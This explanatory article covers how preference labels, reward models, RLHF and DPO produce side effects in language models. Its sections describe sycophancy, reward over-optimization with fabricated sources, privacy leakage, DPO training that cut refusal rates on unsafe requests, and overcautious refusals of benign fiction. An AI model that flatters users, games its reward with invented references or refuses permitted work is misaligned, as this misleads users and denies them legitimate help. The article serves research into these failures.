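# Side effects of preference data and reward models on language model behaviour

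## How preference labels become model behaviour

During pretraining, a developer adjusts a large language model's billions of parameters until the model assigns high probability to the words that come next in a large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. Much of this later training uses preference labels. A person or another AI model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt and the two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", form a preference pair. The method is popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*.

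Most preference labels record overall quality or helpfulness. Developers noticed early that training on them also changes behaviour that no labeller judged. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, described an "alignment tax", in which training only on customers' tasks could make a model worse at some academic language tasks. OpenAI reduced this effect by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training data.

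### One pair, from label to policy

In an invented example, the prompt is "What caused the stock market crash of 1929, and where can I read more?" Following the standard procedure, the developer samples two answers from a model that has already had some training. Answer A has four confident paragraphs and ends with a link to a web page that does not exist. Answer B has two accurate paragraphs and no link. The labeller reads both, does not click the link, and picks A.

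That choice carries very little information. It does not record whether the reason was the length, the tone, the facts or the link. As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

Developers often use the pair first for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers. Training lowers the loss −log π(A | x), where x is the prompt and π is the policy, the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers. This makes every part of A more probable, including the dead link, and doesn't use answer B. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran SFT on chosen answers in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT team used demonstrations that labellers wrote.

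Next comes the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for any answer y. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, that loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, so wrong predictions change the parameters most.

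Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to give high scores to whatever separates chosen from rejected answers. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists some of what that single score has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface. The scores also fit the labellers' choices only loosely. The reward model that Li and colleagues used agreed with the labellers on 69% of pairs it was not trained on.

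Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then turns scores into behaviour. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO raises the probability of high-scoring answers. (GRPO, a newer algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average.) No person reads these answers. The objective is

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

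where π₀ is the model before this stage. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part, and β sets its price. At β = 0.05, the value in Li and colleagues' PPO runs, an answer that has become ten times likelier costs 0.05 × ln 10, about 0.12 points of reward. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It limits the total movement and has no separate term for honesty, privacy or anything else.

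*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by e², about 7, when β = 0.5, and by e¹⁰, about 22,000, when β = 0.1. Real training runs may not reach that optimum, but the formula shows how a modest difference in score can become a large difference in behaviour.

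Their method, DPO, turns the solution around. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy implies a reward, namely β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the need for a separate reward model:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x)/π₀(B | x)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls when the policy has increased the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor, relative to its starting value, than the rejected answer's. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If A then doubles in probability and B halves, with β = 0.1, the loss drops to 0.63. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

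Imitation and comparison can have opposite effects when trained on the same data. Li and colleagues used an automatic toxicity detector on their training pairs and found that 5.7% of chosen answers scored as highly toxic, against 8.6% of rejected ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO use the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, which favours the less toxic ones. That would explain why they saw toxicity rise slightly after SFT and then fall, although the net change was probably within the margin of error.

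### The labellers and their instructions

Three sources of general-purpose preference data recur in the research. The oldest is Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied about 80% of the data, and Upwork freelancers supplied most of the rest. In about 118,000 comparisons, the workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In another 44,000, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which counts as the rejected one.

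Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, collects votes from the general public. Visitors type any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site gives voters no grading rubric because a consistent one would be hard to set across so many people. They counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million. The votes are mainly used to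 rank models publicly, but the site has also released some of them as preference data.

Judgments of which answer is better go out of date more slowly than judgments of whether an answer is good enough, which is a clear advantage of the comparative format. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat during 2024.

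For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and used GPT-4 instead of human labellers to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. One of their reward models used the plain average of the four scores, and people who build preference pairs from the data commonly pair the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. If one answer scores 5, 3, 3 and 5 on the four qualities and another scores 3, 5, 5 and 2, the averages are 4.0 and 3.75. The less truthful and less honest answer then becomes "chosen", and the pair does not record that it won on instruction-following and helpfulness.

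AI labelling has spread well beyond this dataset. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements based on written principles. According to Lambert, many teams now skip human data because of its cost, though the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

Another approach scores each answer against a rubric, an explicit list of criteria, instead of comparing it with another answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics were first used for evaluation and then, from about 2023, to guide training as well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum, Σ wₖ × s(cₖ, x, y), where s is an AI judge's score for criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight.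 The policy then trains on this reward, typically with the same KL penalty as before.

Some rubrics apply to every prompt and others to only one. The template in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each item for a single question as essential, important, optional or "pitfall". *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rubrics improve on pairwise labels by showing which criteria an answer met. However, a rubric covers only the criteria on its list. For the 1929 question, a pitfall item about invented sources would penalise answer A, but if nobody thinks to write that item, the dead link does not lower its score.

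### Side effects, spillover and drift

The target property is the quality that the labels or the reward were meant to improve. A side effect is a change, for better or worse, in any other property. The best-known side effect is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Spillover is narrower: training for one trait, or against one category of harm, changes another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed models towards each of 24 traits in turn, by prompting or by training, and measured the rest. They define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

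S(A → B) = score on B after pushing A − score on B before

An AI judge rates answers from 0 to 100. The researchers then stretch the ends of the scale and divide by the spread of scores so that shifts in different traits can be compared.

They also found that models changed in characteristic ways whichever trait they trained for. They call this drift. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was back towards the base model, the version from before instruction training. Drift makes it harder to tell how much of a change comes from the trained trait. If training for politeness raised a model's willingness to take risks by 0.4 units, but training for nearly anything else raised it by 0.3, politeness would account for only about 0.1. A study with one trained model and one baseline would report the full 0.4 and could not separate the two effects.

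### Silence, unnoticed reward and conflict

The information that preference labels carry about a property nobody asked labellers to judge depends on how that property differs between the chosen and rejected answers. Sometimes it does not differ. For example, a choice between two poems about a goldfish holds no information on whether a model should repeat a stranger's phone number. If that behaviour changes anyway, the cause must be drift or the way training on one thing generalises to others.

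In other cases the property does differ between answers, and labellers reward it without noticing. In Anthropic's data, for example, workers were told to favour honesty but still preferred some answers with dead links to made-up references. Better labels could help here, because a helpful answer doesn't need a false link, and a labeller who clicked on the links would have chosen differently.

Conflict is harder to repair, because on some prompts more of the target property means less of the other. Li and colleagues tested privacy by giving a model someone's personal details, stressing that they were private, and then asking for them. An answer that complies is helpful in the narrow sense but also leaks private information. Leakage rose after training, mostly at the PPO or DPO stage. The researchers attribute this to helpfulness comparisons that reward compliance with the latest request, though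 they did not test that explanation separately.

Bai and colleagues found the same kind of conflict between their two label sets. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. More careful labelling cannot resolve such conflicts. Someone has to decide which property takes priority, and the later evaluation may use different priorities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, labellers prioritised helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

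### Relative and absolute change

Published effect sizes include both absolute changes, in percentage points, and relative changes, in percent. Li and colleagues asked models whether plainly immoral acts were wrong and counted how often the models failed to object. The average failure rate was 56.8% before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. These are drops of 18.5 and 16.5 percentage points, or 33% and 29% of the starting rate. The paper's headline figure, a 31% improvement, is the average of the two relative drops. If the researchers had counted successes instead, the same results would have been a rise from 43.2% to 61.7% and 59.7%, a relative gain of about 40%.

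The choice between relative and absolute change matters most when comparing effects. The same paper reports that stereotypical bias, the share of biased statements a model agreed with, rose by 150%, which looks five times as large as the 31% gain in ethics. In absolute terms, agreement rose by more than 40 points, from under 0.4 to over 0.8, while ethics gained about 17 points, so the ratio is closer to two and a half. The paper's 25% fall in truthfulness is even harder to interpret without its baseline, because it would be 5 points for a model that began at 20% accuracy and 15 points for one that began at 60%.

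## Theories of why rewarding one quality changes others

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also predicts side effects. A property that nobody judged becomes more common if answers with it tend to score above average, and less common if they score below. Most theories of side effects either build on this result or explain how real training departs from it.

### Covariance with the reward

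A smaller β makes it cheaper to move away from the starting model, so t = 1/β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. For a given prompt, the best policy is

π_t(y) = π₀(y) × e^(t r(y)) / Z_t

where dividing by Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let g be any property of an answer. For agreement with the user, g is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the policy is

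E_t[g] = Σ π₀(y) g(y) e^(t r(y)) / Σ π₀(y) e^(t r(y))

Differentiating e^(t r) with respect to t gives r e^(t r), so the quotient rule yields

dE_t[g]/dt = E_t[g r] − E_t[g] × E_t[r] = Cov_t(g, r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the property and the reward over the answers the policy currently gives. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward can have different side effects on different models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a matching result for the total change, which equals the covariance of g and e^(r/β) under the starting policy, divided by Z.

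Suppose a user states an opinion and asks for help. Of the starting model's answers, 30% are helpful and agree with the user, 20% are helpful and disagree, 20% are unhelpful and agree, and 30% are unhelpful and disagree. If a reward model gives 1 point for helpfulness and nothing for agreement, the reward still has a positive covariance with agreement of 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05.

At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of each helpful answer by e, about 2.72. Helpful answers rise from 50% to 73% of the total, and agreement rises from 50% to about 55%. Agreement can never pass 60%, because 60% of the starting model's helpful answers agree and all helpful answers get the same score. If the reward model also gives 0.3 points for agreement, agreement can rise above 60%.

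| KL penalty β | Agreement, reward for helpfulness only | Agreement, with 0.3 added for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

When only helpfulness earns reward, the policy eventually gives only helpful answers. These all score the same, so the covariance falls to zero and the correlation in the policy stops raising agreement. When the reward also gives agreement a weight of 0.3, helpful answers that agree still outscore helpful answers that disagree, so the covariance stays positive until disagreement has vanished. The two causes would be hard to tell apart in an experiment at a single moderate β, since 0.55 and 0.62 are both modest increases.

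### Starting rates and rare high scores

For a yes-or-no property, training multiplies the odds of the property by exactly m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among the starting model's answers that have the property and m₀ is the average among those that lack it. Doubling the odds raises agreement from 50% to 67%, but only from 1% to 2%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, should therefore become only slightly more sycophantic.

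The direction of the effect can change with the strength of training. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. The disagreeing answers all score 0.1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.05, so very weak training makes agreement slightly rarer. At β = 1, the exponential gives the rare high-scoring answers so much weight that agreement rises to 69%. Comparing average scores, the usual way to check a reward model for bias, would predict the wrong direction at that strength.

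Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction with public reward models. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

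The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. But best-of-N does not update the model, so this result does not show how training on one prompt affects behaviour on another. They also found more sycophancy in a PPO-trained model than in its SFT predecessor across all the prompts. This is consistent with the theory but does not follow from it, because if the reward favours agreement on only a minority of prompts, the overall change depends on the size of the score gaps and on how often the model agreed to begin with.

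### How a reward model comes to favour agreement

The simplest theory is that labellers' tastes cause the side effects, and a mild taste is enough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if agreement has a weight of 0.3, a labeller choosing between two equally helpful answers picks the agreeing one 57% of the time. With β at 0.1, this slight preference leads the policy in the four-group example to agree 97% of the time.

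A reward model can learn how much weight to give agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a disagreeing one. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labellers correctly, the agreeing answer's average log-odds of winning these mixed pairs determine which side gets the higher average score. The side that wins more often can therefore get the lower average score. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, it wins 54% overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model will on average score disagreement slightly higher.

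Under the same theory, the smallest penalty that would keep agreement at its starting rate is β × ln(m₁/m₀). In the four-group example with the 0.3 bonus, this is 0.49 points at β = 1. The penalty exceeds 0.3 because it has to cancel both the labellers' taste for agreement and the correlation between agreement and helpfulness. Subtracting 0.3 would remove only the labellers' taste, and agreement would still rise to 0.55. Either penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training.

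A reward model can also come to favour agreement when labellers do not prefer it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats reward modelling as a causal inference problem, where the aim is to identify which features of an answer made the labeller choose it. Preference data can be used to identify them only if the relevant features occur in every combination. In the paper's example, complete answers usually need some length, so few answers are both brief and complete, and the data contain little information about how much labellers value each quality separately.

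In the extreme case, every helpful answer in the data agrees with the user and every unhelpful one disagrees. If a reward model gives w₁ points for helpfulness and w₂ for agreement, weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit the labels equally well, because the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. When training later produces an answer that agrees without helping, the three reward models score it 0, 1 and 0.5. Giving points for a feature other than the one the labellers rewarded is called reward misattribution.

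If helpfulness and agreement are only partly correlated, so that the data include both agreeing and disagreeing responses at each level of helpfulness, and labellers judge only helpfulness, enough comparisons will bring the reward model's weight on agreement down to zero. But a reward model that measures helpfulness badly will still give weight to agreement, because checking facts is hard and recognising agreement is easy, so agreement helps it predict which response labellers chose.

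Kobalczyk and van der Schaar identify a further problem when the people who label the answers also wrote the prompts. Medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. A reward model trained without information about who asked may learn to reward jargon in medical answers generally. Randomly assigning prompts to labellers would break the link between labellers' preferences and the prompts they judge, but many datasets were collected without it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, and Anthropic's crowdworkers rated replies in conversations they had started.

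Sycophancy may be especially sensitive to having the same people write prompts and label answers. Someone who holds a false belief is likely to write it into the prompt and then prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate people for the two tasks would produce less sycophantic reward models. To test this, researchers could give the same prompts and answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent labellers, then compare the resulting scores.

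### Labellers with different aims

Pooling labels from people who want different things creates a related difficulty. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is not part of the reward model's input, including the labeller's identity, circumstances and the instructions they received.

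Their main example is a chatbot that advises US students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers without information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on customers' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grants.

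Suppose 80% of customers are high-income and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information is better overall, because the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But each comparison records only which answer won, and the answer with the grant information loses 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry score for including it is therefore ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.4, which favours leaving it out.

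Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to appear, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of wins against the others. Under this rule, adding an option can reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, but A wins 60% of its comparisons overall and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore scores B higher, though it would have scored A higher if C had not been in the data. The rule also gives labellers an incentive to misreport their preferences, since a false ranking can help their favourite more than an honest one.

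The instructions given to the workers who label the data can also be hidden context. A reward model trained on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness labels in Anthropic's HH data is trained without information about which instruction the workers had, so its single score combines the two standards, in proportions that depend partly on how many labels of each type the developer collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a model to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each answer. On the HH data, the distributions were wide where the two standards conflicted. Judging answers by the low end of their distributions made the reward model much less likely to prefer "jailbroken" answers, in which a user has manipulated a language model into helping with something harmful.

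This kind of side effect is uneven across users, unlike one caused by a shared preference for agreement. Average satisfaction may rise while a minority gets worse answers, and an evaluation that reports only the average will miss this.

### Over-optimization

A reward model is accurate on answers like those in its training data, but training a policy against it pushes the policy towards answers that may be unlike them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

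The covariance formula covers this case if g stands for true quality. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are poor, 49% are good, and 1% are worthless but cite impressive sources that don't exist. Their true quality is 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Average true quality starts at 0.49 and rises to 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.78 at β = 0.5, then drops to 0.25 at β = 0.2 and almost nothing at β = 0.1. Early in training, a higher score mostly means a good answer instead of a poor one. Once the poor answers are gone, a higher score mostly means fake sources instead of a good answer, so the covariance changes sign even though the reward model hasn't changed.

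Results from light training may therefore not predict even the direction of side effects under heavy training. An audit of the starting model's answers could also miss the problem, because only 1% of them were harmful. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimization could alter the effects their theory predicts.

### DPO and the third answer

DPO comes from the same formula for the best policy, but its loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. For example, the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt might each start with a probability of 40%, with all other answers sharing the remaining 20%. If training moves the chosen answer to 20%, the rejected one to 2%, and the others to 78%, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58, because the rejected answer's probability shrank by a larger factor. Yet the chosen answer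 is now half as likely, and the data don't show whether the answers that replaced it are any good.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their simplest experiments, they trained small models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Some displacement is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

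Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each possible next word as a vector, and a word becomes likelier as its vector lines up better with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". In a simplified example with two coordinates, the first roughly for affirmation and the second for tone, "No" is (−1.0, 0.2), "Never" is (−1.2, −0.8) and "Yes" is (1.0, 0.3). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.2, 1.0), in which the negative meaning the two answers share has mostly cancelled out. Adding this to the state lowers the score of "Never" by 1.04, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 0.5.

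For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal state vectors over each answer, giving a total s_A for the chosen answer and s_B for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

CHES = s_A · s_B − |s_A|²

Models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, a simple measure of how much two texts differ, did not predict this loss of probability.

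The safety experiment used unsafe requests and two chat models that already refused most of them. For each request, the researchers sampled two answers from the model and marked refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose the preferred answer in those pairs. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results on held-out requests were similar.

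Training here was meant to increase refusals, but it reduced them. A covariance calculation using the reward would have predicted more refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, which supports the proposed cause. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often works well for general instruction-following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. PPO is less prone to this problem because the reward model scores the policy's own answers and could penalise compliance if it became more common.

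### From the ideal policy to real training runs

The covariance formula assumes that training can change the probability of each answer separately. In a real model, all answers depend on the same parameters, and an update that favours one answer changes many others, including answers to other prompts. Evolutionary biology has an equation with a term for each effect. The Price equation divides the change in a trait's average into

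Cov(w, g) / w̄ + E[w Δg] / w̄

where w is the number of offspring, w̄ is its average, and Δg is the difference between offspring and parent. The first term measures selection and the second measures transmission. If w = e^(r/β) and offspring are identical to their parents, the second term disappears and the first is the result that Shapira and colleagues prove. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some forms of reinforcement learning follow the equations of biological selection, but also that the Price equation is only a method of accounting. It holds for any change whatever, so no experiment could refute it.

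In language models, the transmission term includes the effects of generalisation. A log-linear account explains how preference pairs about unrelated subjects can together push the model in the same direction. A persona account holds that training changes which character the model adopts.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it on a range of models and training pipelines. They want to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause, and to give people who disagree about those causes something to measure.

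The covariance formula describes an ideal policy that has already reached its optimum, while Trait Selection Decomposition describes the course of actual training. The formula is still a useful benchmark for training. If a trait grows much faster than its covariance with the reward would suggest, generalisation or a pressure that the reward scores don't capture is probably contributing.

The covariance formula suggests a simple way to try forecasting a change before training starts, which is a harder test than explaining it afterwards. A developer could measure how common a behaviour is and its advantage, which is how far answers with that behaviour score above the average, then multiply the two to get the covariance. In the four-group example, half of the answers agree, and under a reward for helpfulness alone these answers average 0.6 points against 0.5 overall. The covariance is 0.5 ×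 0.1 = 0.05, the same figure as before.

Forecasts of this kind should work best early in training, because a strategy's advantage may change later. A strategy that scores poorly at first can overtake others if the model improves at it faster. The advantage of a strategy also cannot be measured if it never appears in the starting model's answers.

### Evidence that would count against each theory

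The covariance formula is a theorem, so experiments can only show that it does not apply to a particular training run, whereas the other theories could be false. Several of the mechanisms may operate in the same run, so evidence against one explanation for a side effect does not establish any of the others.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the policy | The side effect levels off at the property's rate among the starting model's highest-scoring answers | The property spreads well past that rate |
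| Weight from labellers' tastes | Labellers favour the property when answers are otherwise equal, and the effect grows as β shrinks | Labellers show no such preference, but the reward model does |
| Reward misattribution | Adding pairs that separate the two features removes the unwanted weight | The weight survives many such pairs |
| Hidden context | Reward models trained on separate groups disagree, and the pooled score changes with the mix of labellers | Separate groups produce the same scores |
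| Over-optimization | True quality rises and then falls as the policy moves further from its start | True quality keeps rising along with the reward |
| Likelihood displacement | Chosen answers lose probability, mostly in pairs with high CHES scores | The same side effect appears when chosen answers gain probability |
| Trait Selection Decomposition | Measured training pressures account for the change in a trait's rate | The trait changes by a different amount, or in the opposite direction |

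## Audits of preference datasets and reward models

Several theories of side effects make predictions about the labels or the reward model, which researchers can check before training a policy. A dataset audit examines how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones, while a reward model audit examines which properties raise an answer's score. The two audits can give different results, because a reward model learns imperfectly from the labels and usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model.

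### A method for describing preference data

Many audits start from a list of suspected features, such as length or politeness, and test whether labellers preferred them. These audits cannot find features that are missing from the list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to propose the features instead.

The researchers first use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They subtract answer B's numbers from answer A's, which removes much of what the two have in common. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference from a few features. It has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of some property, negative if B has more, and zero if the two don't differ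 in that property.

At this point a feature is only a pattern of numbers, so GPT-5 reads five pairs for which the feature has large values and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer in each pair fits the description better. If those marks do not correlate reliably with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature.

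The last step brings in the labels. For each remaining feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × z + c × ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function, as in the DPO loss. The length term matters because labellers often prefer longer answers. Without it, any feature that tends to occur in longer answers would seem to be preferred for its own sake.

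Each result is a change in win rate, calculated as A's predicted chance of being chosen when A has more of the feature minus its chance when B has more, with length held constant. A change of −31 points means that, between two answers of the same length, the one with more of the feature is chosen about 34.5% of the time and the other about 65.5%.

The features explain much more in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same labels averaged 0.766, so the features recovered about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for Anthropic's HH data, which means the features don't capture most of what a reward model learns from HH.

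Some labellers had also explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for randomly picked inactive features.

### Datasets that reward opposite things

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding. Besides Arena and HH, these included the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, as well as PRISM and Community Alignment, in which participants discussed topics related to their values with a model. Another dataset came from Reddit and used upvotes on comments as labels.

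| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| HH | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
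| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Refusing was the most unpopular feature in the Arena data. Movva and colleagues report that the response pairs with the largest values for this feature mostly involved toxic requests that one model correctly refused. But their published examples also include a request for a spoof interview in which a plane-crash survivor hints at having eaten the other passengers, which is dark fiction rather than dangerous advice. The 31-point penalty for refusing probably reflects both a preference for harmful content and annoyance at overcautious models.

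Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 34.5% corresponds to a score 0.64 points lower than the alternative's. If a reward model learned exactly that gap, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would cut the odds of refusing such requests by a factor of about 600. The 14-percentage-point effects in HH correspond to a score gap of 0.28 points, close to the 0.3-point preference for agreement that raised agreement from 50% to 97% in the four-group example.

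Developers often mix preference datasets, but two popular ones, Arena and HH, differ on whether refusals are preferred. If refusing and engaging are treated as opposites, the responses differ in this way in 16% of Arena pairs, where refusals lose by 31 points, and in 9% of HH pairs, where refusals win by 14 points. In a mixture with equal numbers of Arena and HH pairs, refusals would lose by about 15 points on average across the pairs that differ in this way. The mixture would still discourage refusals, but about half as strongly as Arena alone.

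That average would describe the result only if the reward model treated all refusals alike. Arena's refused requests are often for fiction or sexual role-play, while HH workers deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example with questions about theft or violence. A reward model might learn to favour compliance with the first kind of prompt and refusal of the second, or it might fail to distinguish them. A label's source dataset is another case of hidden context. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets could cancel preferences out or have unexpected effects, but they did not train on a mixture. When they flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of Arena's refusal pairs, a reward model trained on the data became much more likely to favour safe answers.

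The datasets also conflict on tone. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH. Informality was popular in Arena, but PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the cross-dataset comparison.

### Good choices that could teach the wrong lesson

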